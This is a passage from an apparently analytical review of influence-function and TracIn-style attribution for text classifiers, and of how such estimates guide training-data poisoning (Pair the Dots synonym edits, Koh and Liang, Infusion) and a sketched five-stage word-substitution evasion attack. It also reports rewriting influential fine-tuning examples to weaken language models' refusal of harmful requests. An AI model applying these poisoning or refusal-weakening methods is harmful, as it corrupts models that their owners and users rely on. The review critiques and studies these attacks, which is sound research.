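Meng and colleagues chose the gradient because it is a differentiable function of the model's parameters. The influence function can therefore take $w$ as the quantity to explain, in place of a loss or a probability:

$$I(z, w) = -(\nabla_\theta w)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z)$$

This estimates how the saliency of a word in the input would change if the training example $z$ got slightly more weight. The result has one number per embedding coordinate, and their sum is the influence on the saliency score.

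The same quantity also describes what happens when the input changes. The influence of $z$ on the predicted probability is $-\nabla_\theta S(E)^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$. The Hessian and the gradient of $z$ come from the training data and the finished parameters, so they do not depend on the input. Differentiating with respect to the word's embedding therefore affects only the first factor, and because the order of differentiation does not matter,

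$$\nabla_e\!\left[-\nabla_\theta S(E)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)\right] = -(\nabla_\theta w)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z) = I(z,w)$$

If a training review strongly influences the saliency of "best", a small shift in the embedding of "best" strongly changes how much that review influences the prediction.

However, a review can influence the prediction without influencing the saliency. If the one-weight model had 14 positive and 3 negative training reviews, its weight would be 1.54. The saliency of "best" peaks at that weight, so a small change in the weight hardly affects the saliency. Every review's influence on the saliency would be close to zero, although each would still affect $p$. Ranking examples by $I(z,w)$ can therefore miss reviews that strongly affect the label.

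To score a single word in a training review, Meng and colleagues replace it with the token that stands for an unknown word and compute the influence again. With $\tilde z_t$ as the review after its $t$-th word has been replaced, the word's score is

$$I(x_t, w) = I(z, w) - I(\tilde z_t, w)$$

Scoring each word requires one more gradient, so a 20-word review needs 20 gradients in addition to its own. Ranking whole reviews first and scoring words only in the top few therefore takes less computation. The four-review model uses only the word "best", so erasing it from a review has the same effect as deleting the review.

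### Saliency in the four-review model

Deleting a positive review changes the weight by an estimated −0.333. The derivative of the saliency with respect to the weight is

$$p(1-p)\,\big[1 + \theta(1-2p)\big] = 0.1875 \times 0.451 \approx 0.0845$$

so the estimated saliency falls by 0.028. Retraining gives $\theta = \ln 2$ and a saliency of 0.154, which is a fall of 0.052, almost twice the estimate. The table also shows the effect of deleting the negative review, and it compares the saliency with the drop in $p$ when someone deletes "best" from the input.

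| Deleted training review | Saliency, estimated | Saliency, retrained | Drop in p, estimated | Drop in p, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| One positive | 0.178 | 0.154 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| The negative | 0.290 | approaches 0 | 0.438 | approaches 0.5 |

For the negative review, the saliency estimate has the wrong sign. The formula predicts a rise to 0.290, which is higher than the saliency can be for any weight in this model. Retraining instead lowers the saliency toward zero, because the model becomes so confident that a small shift in the embedding has almost no effect. However, the prediction depends on "best" more than it did before retraining, and deleting the word from the input now lowers $p$ from nearly 1 to 0.5.

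The estimated drop in $p$ at least moves in the right direction, which suggests tracing the effect of removing a word instead of its gradient. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, did this with the loss. They mask a phrase $a$ in the training example and a phrase $b$ in the test text $z'$. Apart from the sign, which papers set differently, their score is

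$$-\big(\nabla\ell(z'_{-b}) - \nabla\ell(z')\big)^{\top} H^{-1} \big(\nabla\ell(z) - \nabla\ell(z_{-a})\big)$$

where $z'_{-b}$ and $z_{-a}$ are the masked texts. This estimates how much phrase $a$ contributed to the extra loss that masking $b$ causes. It is closer to word sensitivity than $I(z,w)$ is, although a mask is only one possible replacement.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a version without the Hessian. They object that the checkpoints TracIn uses can be far from the finished model, so they create three variants of the finished model, each one small training step away, and sum the gradient products over these variants. An attacker who has only the final parameters could do the same with suitable training data. Their main test of these methods measures whether the traced phrases are similar in meaning to the test phrase, so it doesn't show whether changing them would affect the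 prediction.

### What Pair the Dots found

Most of the tracing results in *Pair the Dots* are plausible. For the test sentence "i loved it!", the training reviews that contributed most to the saliency of "loved" mostly contained "love" or "loved" and were positive. The list for a TreeLSTM, a network that combines words along the grammatical tree of the sentence, also included a review that began "an ideal love story", where "love" refers to a genre. BERT's list had "i like this movie a lot!" in that place instead. Meng and colleagues suggest that this difference explains BERT's better performance, but one test sentence is weak evidence for that.

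Another test sentence called a film vulgar and mean before ending "but i liked it". BERT's most influential training example for it was a review of a documentary about the philosopher Jacques Derrida, which dismisses the film as an introduction to his theories but praises it as a portrait. The review also follows a complaint with praise, but does not contain "liked". The method can therefore find influence between texts that share a pattern but not the salient word.

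The researchers attribute the mistake about "best" to the classifier's failure to tell praise from the neutral phrase "the best way". The five reviews they list make this explanation less certain. One contains "the best way to describe it", so the model had seen a neutral use, and another calls a film one of the greatest without using "best". When the researchers looked at the correct, negative label instead, the traced training words included "shallower", "below" and "lower". The classifier had apparently also learned cues for the correct label, but they were too weak.

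Meng and colleagues picked these sentences as illustrations and did not check them by deleting the traced reviews and measuring the saliency again. They did retrain models in their attack experiments, but there they measured changes in accuracy, not saliency.

### TracIn-WE: influence through word embeddings

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) shows how to divide a training example's influence among its words without erasing any of them. Researchers often save computation by using only the gradients of a network's last layer. That layer receives a summary of the whole text, and every training example updates the same parameters. As a result, many examples get large influence scores that mostly cancel out. On a data set of toxic comments, one training comment appeared among the 20 strongest supporting or opposing examples for 39 of 40 unrelated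 test comments.

To measure the problem, Yeh and colleagues added up the sizes of the updates from individual examples and divided the total by the distance the parameters actually moved. In a small network that sorted news articles into four categories, this ratio was 1,863 for the word-embedding layer and 2,966 for the last layer. The gradients of different articles were also more alike in the last layer, where their average cosine similarity was 0.23, than in the word-embedding layer, where it was 0.035.

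Their method, TracIn-WE, applies TracIn to the table of word embeddings. The table is large, with about 23 million parameters in the smaller standard BERT, but a text only produces gradients for the words it contains. A product of two texts' gradients is therefore zero except for shared words, and TracIn reduces to a sum over them:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,z') = \sum_i \eta_i \sum_{v \,\in\, x \cap x'} \nabla_{e_v}\ell(z;\theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_v}\ell(z';\theta_{t_i})$$

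Here $x$ and $x'$ are the training and test texts, and $v$ runs over the words they share. The term for each $v$ is that word's contribution.

These gradients are closely related to saliency. For a word that occurs once, the gradient of the loss is $-w/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. A shared word contributes a lot if the prediction is very sensitive to it in both texts and the two gradients point in similar or opposite directions. TracIn-WE estimates influence on the loss, whereas *Pair the Dots* estimates influence on the saliency of a chosen word.

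The same training word can matter a lot for one test text and hardly at all for another. Yeh and colleagues describe a training comment, labelled non-toxic, that contains both "if you're too lazy to fix tags yourself" and "end it". For a toxic test comment that calls someone too lazy to remember anything, "lazy" contributed −7.6 of a total score of −9.2. For a second toxic comment, which mentions the lazy days of summer and then tells the reader to end their life, "end" contributed −3.12 of −3.45 and "lazy" only −0.25. The scores are negative because the training comment has the opposite label and pushed the model away from the correct answer.

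The method counts only shared words, but the gradients pass back through the whole network and so carry information about context. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the word "not" contributed 0.34 between two examples that both used it to say someone did not like something. It contributed −0.05 between one of these and an example containing "not only … but".

### Deletion tests

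Yeh and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting the training texts that most supported or most opposed the correct label for a test text and retraining the model. For the two smaller data sets, they deleted between 10 and 100 texts at a time and averaged the results over ten retraining runs. The table gives the average change in the model's score for the correct label. Deleting supporting texts should lower that score, and deleting opposing texts should raise it. MNLI is the sentence-pair task, for which they used a version of TracIn-WE that keeps only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text. RoBERTa is a later variant of BERT.

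| Data set and model | Supporting texts, last layer | Supporting texts, embeddings | Opposing texts, last layer | Opposing texts, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, small BERT | −0.013 | −0.100 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| News articles, small BERT | −0.021 | −0.166 | 0.028 | 0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.006 | −0.198 | 0.026 | 0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001 | −0.030 | 0.003 | 0.033 |

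For the first two rows, deleting ten texts chosen with TracIn-WE had a larger effect than deleting 100 chosen with the last layer. The effects on RoBERTa were much smaller, about twice their standard deviation.

These results show that the last layer is a poor choice, but the evidence for preferring the first layer to all the others is weaker. In the small news network, using every layer did almost as well as using only the first, the embeddings. *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, presented at ICLR 2026, disputes the preference for embeddings in large language models.

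Yeh and colleagues also tested the word contributions directly, on 40 toxic-comment predictions that were wrong but not confident. For each, they used TracIn-WE to find the 200 most strongly opposing training comments and replaced the single most harmful word in each comment with a blank token. Retraining then corrected the mistake 70% of the time, and the model's overall accuracy fell by less than 0.02%. When they chose comments and words with last-layer influence functions instead, retraining corrected 30%, the same as retraining on the unchanged data. The words TracIn-WE picked evidently mattered, at least for predictions near the boundary between labels.

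### The objection about shared words

TracIn-WE gives a score of zero to any word that appears in only one of the two texts, so it could miss training examples that express the same thing differently. Yeh and colleagues reply that BERT and similar models add the same start and end tokens to every text, and that the gradients of these tokens reflect the meaning of the whole text. In two pairs of sentences with no ordinary words in common, the start and end tokens contributed 1.15 to the score of the pair with similar meanings and −0.05 to the score of the other pair.

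To test this, they restricted the toxic-comment ranking to the tenth of the training data with the least word overlap. Deleting the top supporting comments lowered the score for the correct label by 0.018, compared with 0.006 for the last-layer version of TracIn. Deleting opposing comments raised the score by 0.026, compared with 0.010 for the last-layer version.

The researchers kept the word embeddings fixed during training to get this result. This weakens the reply, because TracIn is supposed to add up the effects of actual parameter updates, and a fixed layer has none. In that experiment, TracIn-WE can only measure similarity between texts. When the embeddings were trained as usual, none of the methods worked. Deleting supporting comments slightly raised the score, and deleting opposing comments slightly lowered it. Yeh and colleagues conclude that texts without shared words have little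 influence on each other. If so, TracIn-WE loses little by ignoring such texts, though the experiment deleted at most 100 comments at a time.

The limitation matters more to an attacker who wants to replace words, because a synonym may not appear in the same training texts as the original word. Its score can then drop to zero even if the model treats the two words alike. Yeh and colleagues tried matching words with similar embeddings and saw no particular benefit in the deletion tests. Start and end tokens don't help either, since an attacker can't use them to tell which word to change.

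### Splitting influence in other layers

It is possible to divide influence among words without requiring shared words. A linear layer multiplies the numbers it receives at each position in the text by a matrix of weights. Its gradient is the sum of one term per position, so the influence is too. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for attribution, gives the contribution of position $t$ as

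$$s_t = g_t^{\top} R\, a_t$$

where $a_t$ is the input to the layer at that position, $g_t$ is the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's output there, and $R$ is the test text's gradient for the layer, adjusted by the inverse Hessian if the method uses one. Adding up these contributions over all the positions and layers gives the example's full score.

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses scores of this kind to study language models trained on invented facts. Only a few tokens in each training document carried the relevant evidence, so averaging over the whole document obscured it. In one setting, plain gradient products recovered 1% of the correct documents. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, and also changing the loss raised it to 100%.

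Yu and colleagues change the loss to correct for the tiny gradients of tokens the model already predicts confidently. The usual gradient contains a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token, and their change removes it. In a text classifier, this factor would be the same for every word in a review because the review has only one label. Removing it could change which reviews rank highest, but not the order of the words within each review.

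Yu and colleagues also caution that a token's share of the influence differs from the effect of deleting it. Each position's gradient and input reflect the surrounding words, so deleting "lazy" from a comment would change the contributions of all the remaining words. The unknown-word score in *Pair the Dots* includes these changes because it recomputes the gradient for the altered text.

### Are the traced words sensitive?

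Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether masking words found through training data affects predictions on new texts. They trained BERT to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets. For misclassified tweets, they ranked training examples by a variant of influence functions and used gradients to find the most important word in each example. After they excluded words on a list of hate-speech terms, the most frequent of these important words were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is".

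Masking "white" changed the predicted label in 33.3% of the tweets that contained it. The rate was 13.6% for "you", 12.5% for "is", 10.5% for "@", 7.6% for "!" and 5.0% for "trash", compared with 1.8% for a random word. Tracing found words that were more sensitive than average, but its ranking poorly predicted their sensitivity. For example, "trash" ranked above "you", but masking it changed the label less than half as often.

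Looking only at the misclassified tweets, without the training data, worked about as well. The words and punctuation marks with the highest gradient-based scores in those tweets included "you", "@" and "the", and masking them changed the label between 7.1% and 13.6% of the time. The only more sensitive word found using the training data was "white".

Some predictions also depend on relations between words that no single-word score can capture. Han and colleagues give the example of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where a model may be responding only to how many words the two sentences share. The influential training examples for one such prediction all had this kind of overlap.

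## Changing training examples to flip predictions

An attacker who can edit training texts can use influence estimates to decide which edits to make. If a training example $z$ becomes $\tilde z$, its old gradient drops out of the average and a new one takes its place, so the parameters move by about

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\big(\nabla\ell(\tilde z) - \nabla\ell(z)\big)$$

Multiplying this by $\nabla f$ estimates the change in a prediction. Koh and Liang derived the formula by shifting a little weight from $z$ to $\tilde z$, so the two versions of the example don't have to be similar. The formula therefore applies to replacing a word or changing a label, but they tested it only on images.

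### Altered photographs of dogs and fish

Koh and Liang trained a classifier to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. It labelled 591 of 600 test photographs correctly. For each of these 591, they tried to alter a single training photograph so that the retrained model would mislabel the test photograph. They changed the training photograph's pixels in the direction that should raise the loss on the test photograph, retrained the model, and repeated this 100 times.

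Altering one training photograph flipped the predictions for 335 of the 591 test photographs, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Each of these attacks used its own copy of the training set. Another test targeted 30 pictures of Koh's dog together, and altering one training photograph flipped 16 of those predictions.

The changes were invisible and too small to alter the photographs' 8-bit pixel values. Saving a photograph in a standard 8-bit file would erase them, so a real attacker would need to deliver the pixels at higher precision.

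The setting also made the attack easier. Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of a large network, which amounts to logistic regression on fixed features. Influence estimates are accurate for such models, and retraining adds little randomness. The training set was also small, and they expect the attack to be harder with larger ones.

The attack changed a photograph's pixels by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training photograph and the centre of its class, but when measured in the features that reach the last layer, the photograph moved about as far as the typical distance. The attack pushed it along a direction where the other photographs varied little, and the model overfitted along that direction. Ambiguous photographs made the best targets. The one that flipped 16 predictions showed both a dog and a fish, and the model gave its label a probability of only 77%, the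 lowest in the training set.

### The synonym attack in Pair the Dots

Meng and colleagues applied the idea to text. They edited training examples to change the saliency of words in a test example, using the influence on saliency from the previous section. Their attack has two possible aims:

- Lower the saliency of the word that most supports the correct label, so that the model stops paying attention to it.
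- Raise the saliency of a word that supports a wrong label, so that the model pays attention to it instead.

For the first aim, they find the word in a training example that contributes most to the saliency of the chosen test word. They then look up its synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and keep the one with the best influence score. Because the top-ranked word may not have the most useful synonym, they also try the synonyms of five randomly chosen words. They use a similar procedure for the second aim. After doing this for every test example, they retrain the model on the edited data.

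In one example, the test input is a positive review of the film *A Thousand Acres*, and "finest" and "greatest" are the salient words for the correct label. To weaken these words, the attack changes "perfect" to "flawless" in a positive training review of another Michelle Pfeiffer film. To strengthen "negative" and "underwhelming", it changes "negative" to "unfavorable" and "horrible" to "awful" in a negative training review of a television comedy. The training labels are unchanged and still correct, so this is a clean-label attack.

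Meng and colleagues tested the attack with BERT on two data sets, IMDB (long film reviews) and AG News (news articles in four categories). The table gives the retrained model's accuracy on the test set, in percent.

| Edited training examples per test example | IMDB, first aim | IMDB, second aim | IMDB, both | AG News, first aim | AG News, second aim | AG News, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
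| 0 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| 1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | – | 76.8 | 82.0 | – |
| 2 | 52.0 | 60.5 | 48.7 | 63.3 | 71.5 | 57.5 |
| 6 | 19.7 | 35.3 | 18.4 | 36.2 | 49.2 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 1.8 | 18.4 | 30.6 | 16.5 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 3.9 |

The first aim worked better than the second throughout. Meng and colleagues think it is easier to distract a model from the right words than to make it focus on particular wrong ones. Combining the aims helped further, but often by only a point or two, and they don't report how much accuracy varied between training runs.

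This is a training-set attack. Meng and colleagues call the results adversarial examples, but they stress that their method changes training examples, whereas the usual word-substitution attacks change test examples. Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well influence estimates would guide an evasion attack.

### Two reversed signs

The formulas that Meng and colleagues print for the two aims (Equations 9 and 10) appear to have the wrong signs. They define the influence of an edit on the saliency $w$ as

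$$I(z,\tilde z,w) = I(\tilde z,w) - I(z,w)$$

Replacing $z$ with $\tilde z$ changes the saliency by about $1/n$ times this quantity. An attacker who wants to lower the saliency should therefore choose the edit with the smallest value, but Equation 9 takes the largest. Equation 10 is supposed to raise the saliency of a word for the wrong label, but it takes the smallest.

The model with four reviews confirms this. Suppose the attacker can replace "best" with a word the model ignores, either in a positive review or in the negative one. For the positive review, $I(z,\tilde z,w)$ is −0.113, and the estimated saliency falls from 0.206 to 0.178. For the negative review, $I(z,\tilde z,w)$ is 0.338, and the estimated saliency rises to 0.290. An attacker using Equation 9 would choose the second edit, which has the opposite of the intended effect.

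The mistake may come from Koh and Liang's paper, where one formula for the effect of replacing an example has an extra minus sign before $1/n$. Copying that sign would produce Equations 9 and 10. The formula Koh and Liang used for their own attack is correct. Meng and colleagues' formula for choosing which word to replace is also correct, so their two steps, as printed, work against each other. Accuracy would probably not have fallen so far if their software had used the printed signs, so the error is most likely only in their paper.

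Even with the right signs, the attack targets the label only indirectly. As in the four-review model, a word's saliency can fall because the model has become more confident in the correct label.

### How much the accuracy figures show

The attacker in this experiment has every test example and its correct label before training starts. That may be realistic for someone who wants one particular review mislabelled, but hardly for someone who wants a model to fail on reviews not yet written. Meng and colleagues did not measure accuracy on texts that the edits didn't target, so their results don't show whether the model got worse in general.

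"One edited training example" is also a misleading measure of effort. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews and 25,000 test reviews, so one edit per test review means 25,000 edits, as many as there are training reviews. Ten per test review means 250,000 edits, an average of ten per training review. Each prediction can also be affected by the edits made for other test reviews, because all the edits go into the same training set.

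The AG News figures involve far fewer edits because the data set has 120,000 training articles and only 7,600 test articles. One edit per test article changes at most 6.3% of the training articles, yet accuracy fell by 17.6 points. This result is more striking and hard to reconcile with the milder effects in other experiments. For example, when Han and colleagues deleted the tenth of BERT's training data that was most influential for a single test sentence, BERT's confidence fell by only 6 points.

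The experiment also lacks a control with random synonym edits. Thousands of random replacements might lower accuracy too, since WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word and many of them don't fit the context. Without the control, there is no way to tell how much of the fall from 93.2% to 68.1% is due to the influence estimates.

Random damage can't easily explain the lowest accuracies. Half of the IMDB reviews are positive, so a model that learned nothing would still get about 50% right. At 2.1% accuracy, the model gives the wrong label almost every time, and reversing its answers would make it more accurate than the original model. Only edits tailored to the test reviews, or an error in the experiment, would produce accuracy this low.

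In the four-review model, an attacker could reverse a prediction by swapping synonyms in the training reviews while keeping every label correct. Suppose the attacker replaces "best" with "finest" in the three positive reviews, one at a time, and leaves the negative one alone. The probability of a positive label for a new review containing "best" falls from 0.75 to 0.67 after the first replacement and to 0.5 after the second. It approaches zero after the third, because the only training review that still contains "best" is negative.

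BERT should be harder to mislead this way. Before fine-tuning on film reviews, it has learned from large amounts of general text that "best" and "finest" occur in similar contexts. A long review also contains many other clues to its label. It would therefore be surprising if synonym edits made BERT misclassify every IMDB test review, and the result needs a replication that also includes random edits and a separate set of untargeted reviews.

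### Using the same method for repairs

Meng and colleagues also reversed the two aims to correct mistakes. They took examples the model got wrong in a development set, separate from the training and test data, and edited training examples to direct the model toward the right words. This time, they added the edited copies to the training set and kept the originals. They also allowed antonyms, since the edits no longer had to preserve the meaning.

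Test accuracy rose by at most about one percentage point, with four edited copies per mistake. It fell sharply with more than eight copies, which the paper attributes to overfitting the development set. The gain is small partly because accuracy had little room to improve. On IMDB, where the original error rate was 6.8%, a one-point gain would remove about 15% of the errors.

Unlike the attack, the repair experiment tested whether edits chosen for some texts affect the predictions for others. The modest gain suggests a limited effect, although an attack might generalise better than a repair. The experiment had no control, such as adding the same number of unedited or randomly edited copies. Because the method keeps the original label, replacing a word with its antonym can produce a mislabelled example, such as a review that now calls a film terrible but is still labelled positive.

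### How many training examples support a prediction

For each test text, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip the prediction. They wanted to help people contest automated decisions, but the size of these sets also gives some idea of how many training texts an attacker would have to change.

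Their method adds up the influence estimates for individual training texts, starting with the largest, until the total is enough to change the predicted label. It then updates the parameters as if those texts were gone and looks for a smaller set among them. They checked the result by removing the set and retraining the model. They used only logistic regression, with either word counts or BERT embeddings as input.

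The table shows how often removing the set actually flipped the prediction, and the average size of the sets the method found.

| Task | Flipped, word counts | Average set size | Flipped, BERT embeddings | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 78% | 151 | 72% | 303 |
| Tweet sentiment | 91% | 177 | 68% | 569 |
| Emotions | 91% | 345 | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | 60% | 415 | 44% | 239 |
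| Essay grades | 11% | 134 | 8% | 135 |

To flip a prediction, Yang and colleagues often had to remove dozens or hundreds of training texts, but in one case removing a single review was enough. The model had mislabelled a positive review as negative. The review said that a film "manages to transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing a negative training review that called another film a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy" corrected the label.

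Changing one word usually alters a training text's contribution less than removing the whole text. These results therefore suggest that an attacker who swaps synonyms would often need to edit many training reviews to flip one prediction. They are more consistent with the very large total number of edits in Meng and colleagues' experiment than with the figure of one edit per test example.

Changing a text's label has a larger effect than removing the text. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) adapts the search to find labels to change instead of texts to remove. In the four-review model, relabelling a positive review as negative removes evidence that "best" is a positive word and adds evidence that it is negative. The estimated change in $\theta$ is −1.33, four times the change from deleting the review, and retraining gives $p = 0.5$ instead of 0.67. However, a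 person checking the data can notice a wrong label.

### Infusion: strong on images, weak on text

*Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) includes the kinds of controls that are missing from *Pair the Dots*. It edits existing training examples to increase the probability of an output the attacker chooses, and it estimates influence with EK-FAC, a more accurate variant of K-FAC.

Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of 200 test photographs and each of the ten classes, they altered the 100 most suitable of the 45,000 training photographs, or 0.2%. They then repeated the last of the model's ten passes through the training data, using the altered photographs.

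The probability of the chosen class rose in all 2,000 experiments, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of experiments in which the model predicted that class rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because one of the ten chosen classes was always the model's original prediction. Of the 1,800 experiments in which the chosen class differed from the original prediction, 547 (30%) changed the prediction to the chosen class.

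Random noise with the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the direction of the changes mattered. So did the choice of photographs, since altering 100 random ones was much less effective. Replacing the 100 photographs with copies of the test photograph under the wrong label was more effective than *Infusion*, but someone inspecting the data could spot the copies far more easily.

The effect generally faded when the altered photographs were present for more of the training. This is a serious limitation, because someone who plants altered data in advance can't arrange for the model to see it only at the end. The fading also fits Bae and colleagues' finding that influence estimates describe models that stay close to the existing one.

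Altered photographs made for one type of network sometimes worked on another, with increases of 20 to 50 percentage points for some pairs of classes. Rosser and colleagues report only the best result from three test photographs for each pair, so the typical effect was smaller. They describe the transfer as weak and inconsistent.

The attack did much worse on language models. One test used a small model with about 8 million parameters, trained on 2.1 million simple children's stories. The aim was to make it predict the wrong animal in a story, such as "cat" instead of "bee". Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of the last 64,000 stories that the model trained on, changing about 19 tokens in each, and repeated the training on those 64,000 stories.

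Across 90 pairs of animals, the probability of the chosen animal usually rose, and by more than that of the other animals. But its rank changed in only about 0.1% of the relevant places. The edits were also easy to notice. One story that originally started with "Once upon a time there was a bird cage" now began "Once upon a stern there one", and "bee" appeared in places where it made no sense. Restricting the edits to synonyms would have made them harder to notice but left fewer edits to choose from.

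In another test, a small model learned to encrypt text by shifting every letter by a given number of places. Rosser and colleagues changed the embeddings directly, which a real attacker could not do by editing text. Even so, the model usually remained confident in the correct shift. They conclude that the method mostly strengthens tendencies a model already has, and that there is no good evidence that such attacks would survive a full training run.

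They blame the weak results on text partly on errors in the influence estimates and partly on the difficulty of searching among discrete words. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence estimates performed poorly in most of their tests. They point to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and to uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a language model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. A text classifier has a much simpler output, so these failures don't rule out better results with classifiers.

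### Rewriting influential examples

Luo and colleagues tried to change how often language models decline unanswerable questions, and found that rewriting the answers in influential training examples worked much better than reweighting the examples. They kept each selected question and replaced its answer with either a polite refusal or a statement of readiness to comply. In the main experiments, they rewrote 1,600 of 64,000 examples.

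The table shows how often the models declined unanswerable questions after training with rewritten refusals. Giving more weight to the highest-scoring examples should encourage declining, while giving more weight to the lowest-scoring ones should discourage it.

| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | Highest-scoring examples | Lowest-scoring examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
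| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting influential examples always had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, but the difference was only about two percentage points for the lowest-scoring examples on Gemma3-4B. Without the random control, the gain in that case would have appeared to be seven points. The models also became somewhat more likely to decline questions they should have answered.

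Examples from both ends of the influence ranking were useful, even though reweighting them should have opposite effects. The size of the influence score evidently helped to identify examples worth rewriting, but its sign did not reliably predict which end would work better. For the smallest model, Luo and colleagues also compared influence scores with several other ways of choosing examples, including plain gradient products and high loss, and found that influence scores gave the largest lasting effect.

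Choosing examples by influence had a less consistent advantage when the goal was to weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. On one test, rewriting the most influential examples lowered the safety score from 0.84 to 0.42, while rewriting random ones lowered it to 0.63. On another, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.33 with the most influential examples and to 0.35 with random ones, which is almost no difference. On a third, rewriting random examples lowered the score the most.

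These results offer only limited support for the synonym attack. A new answer changes what a model learns from the example, much like a new label does in text classification, while a synonym is supposed to preserve the meaning. Luo and colleagues show that influence scores can help find good places for a large change, but it is uncertain whether the scores can also find small changes that reliably mislead a text classifier.

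An attacker might not need the victim model's scores to find those places. Luo and colleagues used the smallest model's ranking to choose examples for the other three models, and rewriting those examples generally still had a clearly larger effect than rewriting random ones. The two OLMo2 models shared 41.5% of their 1,600 highest-scoring examples and 49.5% of their lowest-scoring ones. A substitute model can therefore provide a useful ranking, at least when the attacker can rewrite whole answers and has the victim's training data.

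## Using training data to choose which input words to change

An evasion attacker who replaces words has to decide which words to replace and what to replace them with. Training-data attribution could help with the first decision. If a classifier learned from certain reviews that a word signals praise, finding those reviews may show the attacker which word the prediction for a new review depends on. The attacker then edits the new review without changing the training data.

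### The attack in five stages

The attacker needs a model whose parameters and training data they can read. This can be the victim itself or a substitute model. The attack then goes as follows:

1. Find the training examples that most influenced the model's prediction for the input text.
2. Extract the words that these examples share with the input.
3. Rank the shared words by how much they contributed to the influence.
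4. Replace the highest-ranked word or words with near-synonyms.
5. Check that a reader would still give the text its original label and that the victim no longer does.

Suppose a classifier predicts with probability 0.80 that the invented review "A charming film with a gentle, unhurried plot" is positive. An attribution method finds three influential training reviews, and a word-level method such as TracIn-WE divides the influence of each among the words it shares with the input. In the table, a positive number means the word in that training review pushed the prediction toward the positive label.

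| Training review | Label | charming | gentle | unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Charming and gentle from start to finish" | Positive | 0.9 | 0.5 | – |
| "An unhurried and charming family story" | Positive | 0.7 | – | 0.2 |
| "Gentle, but far too long" | Negative | – | −0.4 | – |
| Total | | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

"Charming" has the highest total, so the attacker tries to replace it. Using "delightful" might raise the probability to 0.82, while using "winsome", which the model has rarely seen, might lower it to 0.45. "A winsome film with a gentle, unhurried plot" is still praise, so the attack has worked. "Forgettable" would probably flip the label too, but a reader would agree with the new label, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

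The attacker also has to decide whether to keep the signs when adding up the contributions. "Gentle" comes last in the table because 0.5 and −0.4 nearly cancel. If the attacker ignores the signs, "gentle" scores 0.9 and moves up to second place. The table contains no information about "winsome" or any other replacement. The attacker could repeat the attribution with each candidate in place, but running the classifier on each version takes much less computation.

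### What the attack assumes

For this attack to be worth the trouble, three things have to be true:

- Influential training examples reveal what the model learned about a word.
- Replacing the words they reveal tends to flip the label.
- The ranking tells the attacker something that direct queries would not.

A limited literature search found no study that scores the words of a test input by influence and then replaces them. Koh and Liang used influence to alter training images, and Meng and colleagues used it to alter training texts. *destroR* lists influence functions among the tools for word-level attacks, but the attacks it describes choose words using other signals, such as gradients or each word's effect on the victim model's output. The evidence for the three assumptions therefore comes from related studies, some of which count how often words occur with each label in the training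 data, while others rank words without using influence.

### What training examples reveal about a word

The retraining experiment by Yeh and colleagues supports the first assumption most directly. They blanked out the traced words in the training comments, and the retrained model no longer made most of a set of borderline mistakes, so the original model had learned from those words.

Simpler statistics can reveal some of the same things. *KATG* (Shen, Li and Chen, 2022) studies keyword bias, where a classifier associates a word with a label because the two often occur together in the training data, even though the word's meaning is unrelated to the label. In the paper's example, "Iphone4s" and "Blackberry" occur mostly in negative Amazon reviews, so a classifier may label a favourable review negative if it mentions them.

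To find such words, they compute the gradient for each word in the training sentences and keep the nouns whose scores are in the lowest 30% for their sentence. From the nouns that qualify for both labels, they select the 50 whose frequencies are most skewed toward one label. A ranking that starts with the most salient words in each text would tend to miss these nouns. A text generator then combines a sentence that has one label with six sentences that have the other label and contain the biased words.

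Shen and colleagues used the generated texts to make classifiers more robust. They trained a small network on film reviews with the generated texts added, and it correctly labelled 84.5% of the adversarial texts from four other attacks. When they chose the six sentences at random instead, this fell to 77.7%. Accuracy on ordinary texts, averaged over four data sets, fell from 89.5% to 87.7%.

The biased words evidently mattered to the classifiers, but these figures measure a defence rather than how often the words would flip a label. The generated texts also don't have to keep the original text's meaning. In the paper's example, a positive review of a bicycle becomes a positive review of a phone.

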